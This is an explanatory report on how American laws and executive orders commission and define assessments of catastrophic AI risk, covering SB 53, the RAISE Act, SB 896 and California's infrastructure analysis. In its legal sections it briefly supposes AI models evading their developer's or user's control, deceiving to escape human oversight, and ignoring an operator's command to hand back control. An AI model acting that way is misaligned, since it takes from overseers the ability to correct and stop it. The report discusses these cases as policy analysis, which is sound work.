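# How governments order and scope assessments of catastrophic AI risk

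## What it means to order a risk assessment

A government risk assessment is a study in which public officials set out what could go wrong, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Governments have long commissioned such studies for floods, epidemics and attacks on power stations. Since 2022, American lawmakers, presidents and governors have also commissioned them for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these concern catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that causes very large loss of life or property, though each law sets its own threshold for "very large".

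The instruction usually comes in a statute or an executive order. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An executive order is a written directive from a president or governor to the executive branch, and it rests on powers that the constitution or statutes already give. The choice between them affects whether there is new money for the work, whether companies have to hand over information, and whether anyone still has to finish the study after the next election.

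### What an executive order can do

Demanding a report is one of the oldest uses of an executive order. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for Congress, lists among the earliest examples George Washington's request that the heads of departments send him "a clear account" of their affairs. The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Each order must therefore rest on the president's powers under Article II or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order with such a legal basis has the force of law.

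When courts decide whether a president had the power to act, they use a three-part test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills. Presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorized the act, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president defies Congress. A president who tells the energy secretary to study something is managing his own staff and rarely comes near those limits, which is a large part of why assessments are so easy to order.

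A typical order names an official, a task and a deadline. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the commerce secretary 270 days to produce guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set shorter deadlines, mostly 30 or 60 days.

Even within government, an order may not cover every agency. Biden's order defined "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress has partly insulated from presidential control. These include the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which anyone studying threats to the power grid would want to consult.

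Deadlines are also difficult to enforce. Trump's 2026 order and the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, both end with a clause stating that they create no right anyone could enforce in court. If an agency's report is late or thin, a citizen cannot sue under the order, so the pressure to comply has to come from the person who signed it.

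### What an executive order cannot do

Only Congress can appropriate money, so an executive order cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that no order can draw more from the Treasury than Congress has approved. In orders on AI, Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating AI models, but only as far as "available appropriations" allowed, and Trump told his budget director to find out whether any existing grant program had money available for AI tools that detect software flaws. An agency that receives such an order without new funds has to move staff from other work.

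A president or governor also cannot impose new duties on private companies without a statute that authorizes them. For part of his order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Trump chose a voluntary arrangement in 2026, under which developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly forbids interpreting it to create a mandatory license.

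Governors have found two ways to work within this limit. One is to use the state's purchasing. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first of its kind* (2026) describes an order to explore stricter standards for AI companies that want to do business with the state. This gives the governor leverage mainly over companies that want state contracts. The other way is to ask for advice on changing the law. In September 2026 Newsom told a state agency to advise him on whether a law requiring companies to build a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, would be feasible and effective.

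The last weakness is that a later president can generally revoke any earlier order. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama reversed it again in 2009.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Revoking an order removes the duty to complete an unfinished report or to repeat the assessment the following year, though it does not erase a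 finished report.

California is about to face the same problem. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and only one of the three deadlines in his September order, November 16, 2026, falls within his term. The other two are in May and December 2027. State law already assigns the tasks due on those dates to the agency, so a successor who revoked the order would remove those deadlines but not the tasks. Wolffe (2026) reported on December 2, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom planned one more order to help agencies put new AI regulations into effect faster.

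### How a statute differs

Unlike an executive order, a statute can appropriate money, impose duties on companies and set penalties, and it stays in force until a later legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law, applies to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, with civil penalties for violations (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The companies do these assessments themselves and submit them to the state. California's comparable law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump.

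A statute needs political support from a majority in the legislature and usually a governor's or president's signature. A legislature can also order a study without funding it. Sometimes an executive order comes first and a statute makes its requirement permanent. In 2024, for example, California's legislature wrote into law a version of the infrastructure analysis that Governor Newsom had ordered in 2023.

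The difference in strength between an executive order and a statute is clearest when the two conflict. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The California Governor's Office denounced it the same day, in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), as an attempt to preempt those laws, meaning to override them with federal policy. A president cannot repeal a state's statute by order, but Trump could create a task force to challenge such laws in court, as Spangler describes. Nine months later New York was hiring staff to carry out the RAISE Act and planning to enforce it from January 2027.

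### Two formulas for risk

Most assessments start from a simple product:

risk = likelihood × consequence

Suppose a county lets an AI system run its water pumps, and engineers expect a serious failure about once in 50 years, at a cost of $10 million. (All the figures here and below are invented.) The risk, measured as expected loss, is 1/50 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. This is an average over many years; in any single year, the county loses either nothing or $10 million. A backup system that halved the chance of failure would save $100,000 a year on average, which the county can compare with the system's price.

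Accidents do not pick their targets, whereas attackers do. Security analysts therefore split likelihood in two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, uses the standard version:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the actors who might cause harm, and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, whether in software, institutions or the way people and machines work together. Consequence is the harm that follows. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone attacks the county's pumps, a 10% chance that the attack succeeds, and $50 million of damage if it does. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $1 million a year.

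AI could push up all three terms at once, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. It can make attackers more capable, add opaque software in which faults go unnoticed, and leave less time to respond. If the chance of an attack rises to 40%, the chance of success to 20% and the damage to $75 million, the risk becomes $6 million a year. That is six times the earlier figure, although no term has more than doubled.

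Multiplying the terms is reliable only if the analyst can estimate each one separately, which is often not possible. An attacker who learns that the pumps are badly defended is more likely to try, so vulnerability affects threat. AI adds another complication, loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's or user's control. Poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability, but a system that escapes that oversight is itself a threat, so it is hard to decide which term should cover loss of control.

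### Tail risk and everyday harm

Two risks can have the same expected loss but be very different to assess. For example, a state might use AI to decide claims for unemployment benefits. If the system wrongly rejects 10,000 people a year and each loses $2,000, the total loss is $20 million a year. This is an everyday harm, meaning one that is common or already observed, and limited in each case. Someone might also use an AI model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year and the damage would be $20 billion, the expected loss is again $20 million a year. This is a tail risk, the risk of an outcome that is improbable but far worse than the usual ones.

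Officials can check the estimate for wrongly denied benefits by auditing a sample of rejected claims. They have almost no data for checking the estimate for a catastrophe. Ten years without one would be unsurprising whether the true chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, yet the higher chance makes the expected loss $200 million. Most people also care that a state can repay wrongly denied benefits but cannot reverse deaths, and the average does not reflect that difference.

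Governments have often addressed both kinds of harm in the same document. Biden's 2023 order opened with the risks of fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. A few pages later, it defined a class of AI models partly by their potential to help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or to evade human control through deception.

### What an assessment examines

Assessments also differ in what they take as their object. There are four main candidates: infrastructure, hazards, AI models and proposed safeguards.

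An infrastructure assessment examines how AI could damage the systems that society depends on. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* describes one, in which state agencies jointly analyze the threats generative AI poses to critical energy infrastructure. A hazard assessment compares AI with other possible causes of disaster, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Congress ordered one in 2022. A model assessment tests what particular AI systems can do. Trump's 2026 order provides for one, a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyber operations.

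A safeguard assessment estimates whether a proposed remedy would work. Newsom's kill-switch request falls in this category, as does part of the work of Illinois Governor JB Pritzker's AI Cabinet. According to *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026), the cabinet's members will consider, among other measures, whether AI companies should face strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof that they were at fault.

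Each kind of assessment would examine a different aspect of the same event, such as a blackout that an attacker causes with the help of AI. An infrastructure analyst identifies which substations run software that an outsider could reach. A hazard analyst ranks the blackout against a hurricane. A model tester gives an AI system a copy of the control software and sees whether it breaks in, while someone assessing safeguards works out whether shutting the model down would have stopped the attack in time. None of these assessments can replace the others. A test showing that a model can exploit a flaw doesn't establish how many substations have that flaw.

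After the legal definitions of an AI catastrophe, the sections below take infrastructure, hazards, models and safeguards in that order. The main American measures, by date of signature, are these:

| Date | Measure | Main relevance to risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 23, 2022 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (federal) | Comparison of global catastrophic risks |
| Sep 6, 2023 | Executive Order N-12-23 (California) | Analysis of AI threats to energy infrastructure |
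| Oct 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (federal) | Sector assessments and model testing |
| Sep 29, 2024 | SB 896 (California) | Infrastructure analysis as a statutory duty |
| Jan 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (federal) | Revocation of Order 14110 |
| Jan 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (federal) | Review of actions under Order 14110 |
| Sep 29, 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Safety duties for frontier developers |
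| Dec 11, 2025 | Order on a national AI policy framework (federal) | Task force to challenge state AI laws |
| Jun 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (federal) | Classified cyber tests, voluntary access to models |
| Sep 18, 2026 | Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | Advice on proposed safeguards |
| Sep 22, 2026 | Executive Order 2026-07 (Illinois) | AI Cabinet to assess risks and safeguards |

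## How laws define an AI catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines which events count as catastrophes using two numerical thresholds, a list of causes and a set of exclusions. New York's RAISE Act copies that definition almost word for word. The 2022 federal act on global catastrophic risk and Governor Newsom's 2023 order on energy infrastructure use general phrases and no numbers.

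### California's definition

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

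- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The thresholds exclude small harms. If a model acting on its own tricked a family out of its savings, that would be theft, but the loss would be far below $1 billion. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so an attack that badly hurt 51 people and killed none would qualify. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. Without that exclusion, a 0.1% drop in the stock of a company worth $1 trillion would reach the threshold.

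The single-incident rule excludes harms that accumulate across many incidents. An insurer's AI system might wrongly refuse treatment to thousands of patients over several years, and hundreds might die, but no single refusal would harm more than 50 people. An earlier draft used the looser wording "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July hearing in California's lower house. Under that version, officials could have added up the thefts that a model committed over several months. The final Act does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether a computer worm that hits one company in March and another in June has caused one incident or two.

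The legislature is very unlikely to have meant the single-incident rule to apply only to property damage, though the grammar allows that reading. The list of causes is attached to the same phrase, so it too would apply only to property damage. Any death toll above 50 to which a frontier model contributed would then count, whatever the model had done.

The definition excludes accidents whose causes are not listed. Suppose a hospital's AI system miscalculates doses one night and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough to qualify, and the deaths arguably count as one incident, but dosing errors are not a listed cause.

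The definition also excludes some deliberate attacks. If a criminal plans a cyberattack and directs a model through each step, the model is under human supervision, so the attack doesn't count, however much damage it does. The July draft covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it would have included this attack. The draft also covered any "serious or violent felony" committed with limited human intervention, while the final text names four crimes and leaves out arson. For weapons, a model's assistance is still enough to meet the definition, even if a human is in charge throughout.

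Three exclusions follow the list. The first covers information a model outputs if the public could already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion seems to add little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

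The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a disaster involving a smaller model is not a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. The Act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition of catastrophic risk, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of the company's smaller systems.

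SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the harm an event causes, but describes its likelihood only with adjectives such as "material". A developer might estimate the chance that its model helps someone build a weapon at 1 in 100, or at 1 in 100,000, and the Act does not specify whether either would count as material. The likelihood threshold probably matters more in practice than whether the harm threshold is 50 people or 100, because it determines which risks a company may leave out of its assessments as too unlikely.

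### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, causes and exclusions as California's SB 53, including the rule on share values. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found the scope of the two laws identical apart from a few New York qualifiers. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

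Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

### Definitions without numbers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers disasters of every kind, and its definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, do not mention AI. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The bill's summary, reproduced in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*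 (2022), used the words "significantly harm, set back, or destroy". Dropping "destroy" probably changes nothing, since destroying civilization also harms it.

These definitions don't list causes or require the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow collapse would count, as would an accident that nobody had imagined. They limit what counts only through the words "civilization" and "global scale", which set a far higher bar than California's SB 53. An event could kill 100,000 people in one city, 2,000 times the SB 53 threshold, and it would still be arguable whether civilization worldwide had suffered a setback.

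The same section of the Code defines two looser terms. A "catastrophic incident" is a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in "an area", which could be a single region. "Global catastrophic and existential threats" are those that may cause significant harm to civilization or "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Congress's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which plainly include AI. The infrastructure clause does not repeat the words "global scale", so an official could read it as covering the collapse of one country's power grid.

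Governor Newsom's order, the State of California's *Executive order* (2023), is vaguer still. It required agencies to analyze threats "including those which could lead to mass casualty events and environmental emergencies", but it does not say how many casualties count as a mass casualty event. The order could have used a test from the federal definition of a catastrophic incident, which mentions events that may quickly exceed the resources of state and local authorities. By that test, a few dozen badly injured people might be a mass casualty event in a mountain town but not in Los Angeles.

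The missing number matters less because the order uses the word "including". Mass casualty events are one example of what the agencies should study, so a threat that would kill nobody is still within scope. The order's subject, energy infrastructure and generative AI, is what narrows it. The later statutory version, which Newsom traced to his order in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024), extends the analysis from energy to all critical infrastructure. Its text, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*, repeats "mass casualty events", again without a definition in that section, and drops the environmental emergencies.

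### Four invented cases

Four cases illustrate the differences. In each, we assume the system runs on a frontier model from a frontier developer, since otherwise neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply.

| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | 2022 federal Act (global catastrophic or existential risk) | California's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen made with AI help kills 60 people | Probably yes | No | No |
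| Over a year, 200 deaths are linked to chatbots | Almost certainly no | No | No |
| Faulty AI dispatch software causes a power failure that kills 80 | Probably no | No | Yes, if the software uses generative AI |
| An autonomous ransomware attack costs $1.2 billion and kills nobody | Probably yes | No | Only if it threatens energy infrastructure |

The pathogen case involves a single incident, a toll of 60 where the Act requires more than 50, and a biological weapon, which is on the Act's list. It could still fall outside the definition if the model's help was not "expert-level", a term the Act does not define, or if the information was available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A court would have to decide whether information is "publicly accessible" if each step appeared in some published paper but no paper set out all the steps in order. The July committee analysis describes the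 danger of language models in similar terms, as combining expertise from different fields and making it accessible.

A pathogen release that killed 60 people would not count as setting back civilization under the federal Act. An official assessing global risk would still want to know whether the pathogen could have spread further, because the Act's definition concerns what might happen, and the death toll from one release is weak evidence of that.

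The chatbot case has the most deaths and falls outside every definition. Suppose the victims took their own lives after long conversations with a chatbot. Each death looks like a separate incident, though a lawyer could argue that one faulty update, sent to all users on the same day, was the single incident behind them all. But the lawyer would also need a listed cause. It is hard to describe a harmful conversation as murder or assault, and a chatbot that talks to a user who opened the app has not evaded anyone's control. Even the July draft's "course of conduct" wording would not have solved the problem of finding a listed cause.

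Dispatch software controls which power stations run and how much each one produces. If a mistake by this software caused a blackout that killed eighty people, the deaths would meet SB 53's threshold and single-incident rule, but the cause would not qualify. A human dispatcher who made the same mistake might be charged with manslaughter, which is not among the four crimes the Act lists. The blackout could qualify if the software had ignored an operator's command to hand back control, since that might count as evading its user's control. The Act contains no test for distinguishing evasion from an ordinary malfunction.

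California's 2023 order fits the blackout best. It asked for recommendations on testing systems to detect and avoid "unintended behavior", which suggests that Newsom had accidents in mind as well as attacks. The order covers only generative AI, so it would not apply if the software were a conventional optimization program. The blackout is not a global catastrophic risk, although a grid-wide collapse might fit the looser federal phrase about systemic failure of infrastructure.

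Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could count as a catastrophe under the Act if the attack is autonomous and causes $1 billion in property loss, even if nobody dies. Ransom payments and ruined data are fairly clearly property losses, but much of the cost of such attacks comes from businesses standing idle. If $500 million of a $1.2 billion loss were lost sales, and a court held that lost sales are not property, the remaining $700 million would fall below the threshold. The Act also does not settle whether choosing the targets is "meaningful" oversight if the criminal then starts the program and leaves it unattended.

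### Why 50 people and $1 billion

California's thresholds for an AI catastrophe changed several times before they were settled. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, targeted mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause more than $500 million in damage, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. In July 2025, SB 53 had thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. By September, the first threshold had been lowered to 50 people.

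A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators had made since July "to address opposition concerns". Nearly all of them narrowed the bill. Legislators dropped independent audits, added the exclusions and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But they also halved the casualty figure, which brought more events into the definition, and the list doesn't mention that change.

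The bill's supporters defended its focus on catastrophes more than its numerical thresholds. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, the senator who wrote both bills acknowledged that AI also brings discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams, but said that other bills dealt with those and that SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field". The July committee analysis argued for acting before the evidence is complete. It quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dilemma that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This argument supports assessing rare, severe events, but doesn't help in choosing between a threshold of 50 and one of 100.

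New York's RAISE Act and a draft federal bill then adopted California's figures. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, and her compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept much of the California wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The draft federal bill, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supported SB 53, uses the same two thresholds (Kyrylenko, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, 2026). Matching definitions spare companies from running a separate assessment for each state. But because the later texts borrowed California's thresholds, their agreement isn't independent evidence that those thresholds are right.

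Critics had called such numbers arbitrary well before this. A San Mateo Daily Journal columnist opposing SB 1047 asked what the difference was between $455 million in harm and $550 million. The columnist argued that harm depends on how people use a model, so lawmakers should regulate the harmful uses they already know about.

One defense of numerical thresholds is that even an arbitrary number restrains officials. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, an online explainer, one reader imagined an angry governor stretching the word "catastrophic" to suit his politics. Another replied that the bill was too specific for that, and that the attorney general could try the argument in court but would probably lose. A skeptic in the same thread doubted that California's judges would keep to the text. The four cases give some support to both views. A threshold of more than 50 deaths clearly excludes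 an event that kills 30, but courts have plenty of room to interpret "incident", "expert-level" and "meaningful".

The columnist's point is also weaker against SB 53 than it was against SB 1047. He worried about who would go to prison when a model crossed the threshold. SB 53 has only civil penalties, which apply when a company fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes misleading statements or violates its own safety framework. A company would not be fined because an incident hurt 51 people rather than 50. The exact figure also makes little difference to developers because they assess these risks in advance. A company that fears its model could help someone release a pathogen cannot predict whether 45 people would die or 4,500.

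The objection is stronger when applied to the ratio between the two numbers. Thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage, up from $10 million in the July draft. Neither ratio came with a justification. The figures may also be hard to revise. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by January 1, 2027. That review does not cover the two thresholds, and the Act does not adjust them for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, a $1 billion loss in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the property threshold will gradually cover smaller disasters unless the legislature raises it.

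## California's assessment of AI threats to infrastructure

California's analysis of AI threats to infrastructure began with energy, under Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-12-23 of September 6, 2023. It now covers all critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy. Although the order and the later statute, SB 896, are public, the analysis is secret, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies finished it.

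### What the order asked for

The order's second paragraph assigns the assessment to two centers in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency management agency. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's mission under state law is to make damaging cyber incidents less likely and less severe. It also shares information with other agencies and with utilities. The State Threat Assessment Center analyzes security threats for state leaders. The order also required the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol to take part.

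The paragraph doesn't name the state's Energy Commission or Public Utilities Commission, although their staff presumably know more about power plants and gas pipelines than the Highway Patrol does. The two centers were free to ask the commissions for help.

The agencies had to analyze "potential threats to and vulnerabilities of" critical energy infrastructure, which are the first two terms of the security formula. The phrase about mass casualty events and environmental emergencies covers the third term, consequence. For example, malicious code that opened the valves on an oil pipeline and polluted a river would cause an environmental emergency even if it hurt nobody.

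The order covers harm caused by "the use of GenAI" but does not specify whose use. An attacker might use a model to find flaws in a utility's control software, or a utility might use a model that gives its own control room wrong advice. The requested recommendations had to cover human control of AI systems as well as testing, which makes most sense if the utility's own use counts. That reading matters more now than in 2023. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

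The deadline was March 2024, less than seven months after Newsom signed the order. By then the agencies also had to develop a strategy for assessing similar threats to other critical infrastructure. The order directs them to consult experts from civil society, academia and industry "as appropriate", but as worded this applies only to the strategy, so they could have done the energy analysis without consulting anyone outside government.

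The order required the agencies to give the governor a classified briefing once they had finished. They also had to make public recommendations "where appropriate", without revealing classified information, but they could decide that none were appropriate. The order did not explicitly require a written report, so the briefing could be oral. Cal OES could decide how often to update the analysis.

### A separate report on everyday harms

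The order's first paragraph required a different study, due within 60 days, from four agencies: the Government Operations Agency, the governor's business development office, the state's data and innovation office and the Department of Technology. They had to set out the benefits and risks of using generative AI in state government, focusing on cases where it helps decide who gets essential goods and services.

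The resulting *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (State of California, 2023), published that November, deals mostly with everyday harms. The agencies took seven categories of risk from a framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and added one for effects on workers. They sorted the risks within these categories by comparing them with those of older AI. A data breach is a "shared" risk because older systems have it too. Weaknesses in outside plug-ins and software libraries are an "amplified" risk. "Hallucination", in which a model presents false information as fact, is a "new" risk. The agencies also concluded that a human should review any AI-supported decision about who qualifies for benefits.

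The agencies sorted risks by novelty, which does not show how likely or severe they are, and presented the categories "in no particular order or weight". Their table of safety risks lists help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the same box as profane output. For infrastructure, the agencies referred readers to a "classified joint risk analysis" under the order's second paragraph. The order had called only for a classified briefing, but within three months officials were describing the whole analysis as classified.

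The preamble of the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* lists malicious uses of AI, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, in the same sentence as discrimination. In the signed copy, the footnote on malicious use cites the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that focuses on catastrophic risks, and the footnote on discrimination cites the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order then assigned attacks on the energy system to the security agencies and wrong decisions about benefits to the administrative agencies, with only the Department of Technology assigned to both.

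There were good practical reasons to keep the two assessments separate. People who audit benefits systems rarely know much about substations, and 60 days would have been too short for a serious study of the power grid. But the order did not require anyone to compare the two sets of findings. A governor deciding how to spend $5 million could read a report on wrongly denied benefits and hear a briefing on blackouts, but would have no common scale of likelihood or damage for comparing them.

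Both studies could also omit some risks. For example, a state chatbot might give people the wrong evacuation advice during a blackout. The administrative agencies could treat that as an infrastructure problem, while the security agencies could treat it as a fault in a public service.

### What Cal OES did

The public account of the energy work dates from September 29, 2024, the day Newsom signed SB 896. In his signing message, Newsom (2024) wrote that Cal OES had been working with frontier model companies to analyze risks to energy infrastructure and had brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) repeats this in nearly the same words.

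Involving both groups makes sense because a frontier developer can test whether its model would help someone break into a control system, and a power company knows which of its control systems an outsider could reach. Together they could estimate both threat and vulnerability, which neither could do alone. But neither document names the companies or describes what they did.

The work also seems to have been unfinished. Six months after the deadline, the Governor's Office still said that Cal OES "is working" with the companies. Neither document mentions a completed analysis or a briefing, but this omission is only weak evidence of delay, because officials may not disclose that a classified briefing took place.

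Newsom then told Cal OES to carry out the same assessment with water providers in the coming year, and with the communications sector shortly after. Read literally, "the coming year" meant the water assessment was due by about September 2025. The Governor's Office announced the extension together with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and presented the extension as a response to "potential catastrophic events".

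### How SB 896 made the task permanent

State Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (California Legislature, 2024), wrote parts of the order into the Government Code as section 11549.65. Cal OES (2024) lists its effective date as January 1, 2025. The television station KEYT reported that both houses passed the bill unanimously, and quoted a description of AI's risks as threats to privacy, transparency and fairness. The bill mainly concerned the state's own use of AI, and infrastructure was a small part of it.

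The bill's provision on this analysis changed a great deal in five months. The April draft of the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) stayed close to the order. The director of emergency services would decide how often to do the analysis. The analysis would go to the governor, and the agencies would make public recommendations if appropriate.

In July 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed sending the full analysis to the legislature as well, and struck out the words that made the recommendations public. *SB 896* (2024), the committee's bill analysis for the July 2 hearing, explains three sets of amendments at some length but mentions these two changes only in its summary and the marked-up text. The next draft set a fixed interval of two years.

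The legislature reversed much of this on August 19, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024) show. The final version covers more sectors than the July draft but requires less work from Cal OES and less reporting to legislators.

| | Order of September 2023 | Draft of July 2024 | SB 896 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the analysis | Two centers in Cal OES, with three partners | Cal OES and the two centers | Cal OES |
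| Sectors | Energy, plus a strategy for the others | Energy, plus a strategy for the others | All critical infrastructure |
| Timing | By March 2024, then as Cal OES decides | Every two years | "As appropriate" |
| What the governor gets | A classified briefing | The analysis | The analysis |
| What the legislature gets | Nothing specified | The analysis | A high-level summary each year |
| What the public gets | Recommendations, where appropriate | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

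The Act also dropped two requirements not shown in the table, that Cal OES consult outside experts on infrastructure and that its recommendations address testing and human control. Cost may explain some of the cuts, since the bill went next from the July hearing to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews spending. The Act appropriates no money for the work.

Section 11549.65, which Public.Law lists as still in force in December 2025, appears to make the analysis mandatory, though its wording leaves some doubt. It provides that Cal OES "shall, as appropriate, perform a risk analysis", which on the loosest reading would let Cal OES decide that no analysis was appropriate and never do one. But the section also refers to the analysis as "required" and makes a summary due every year, without the qualifier "as appropriate". Requiring an annual summary would make little sense if the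 analysis were optional.

The better reading is that Cal OES must do the analysis but may choose when, by what method and for which sectors. For example, it could study the water sector in 2025, do nothing in 2026 and send legislators much the same summary twice. Critical infrastructure is not one of the four terms the Act defines, so Cal OES can also decide what the term covers, including whether it covers hospitals.

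The Act also doesn't define "high-level." A single page might be enough, since state law limits the summaries that agencies attach to their other reports to one page. The Act gives no date for the first summary, but it most naturally reads as requiring Cal OES to produce one for 2025 and another by the end of 2026.

### What is public

In August 2026, Cal OES's online *Reports to the Legislature* page had nine entries for 2025, on subjects from earthquake warnings to cybersecurity in schools. None had a title about AI and infrastructure, but one of the cybersecurity reports could contain a short summary of the assessment without mentioning it in the title.

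The list is also incomplete. It had no entries for 2026, but the clerk of the Assembly recorded a Cal OES report on a grant program in July of that year. The clerk's list for that month, in the California State Assembly's *Appendix to Assembly Journal* (2026), has about 60 reports from public bodies but not the AI summary. Cal OES could still have filed the summary in another month of the nearly two years since the Act took effect.

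The summary might also never appear on the clerk's lists. California's *Government Code section 9795* requires agencies to send the clerk any report they must by law submit to legislators, and the journal then records its receipt. The July draft of SB 896 cited this section, but the August amendment removed the citation. The general rule probably applies anyway, though an official could argue that a summary is not a report and send it straight to a committee.

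Two other state pages list work produced under the 2023 order. The State of California's *Reports* page had five reports in July 2026, and the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page had ten items a month later. The listings include purchasing guidelines, workforce training and the benefits and risks report, but not the infrastructure analysis or any recommendations from it. The Government Operations Agency did not lead the infrastructure work, so the omission from its page is weaker evidence than a gap in Cal OES's own list.

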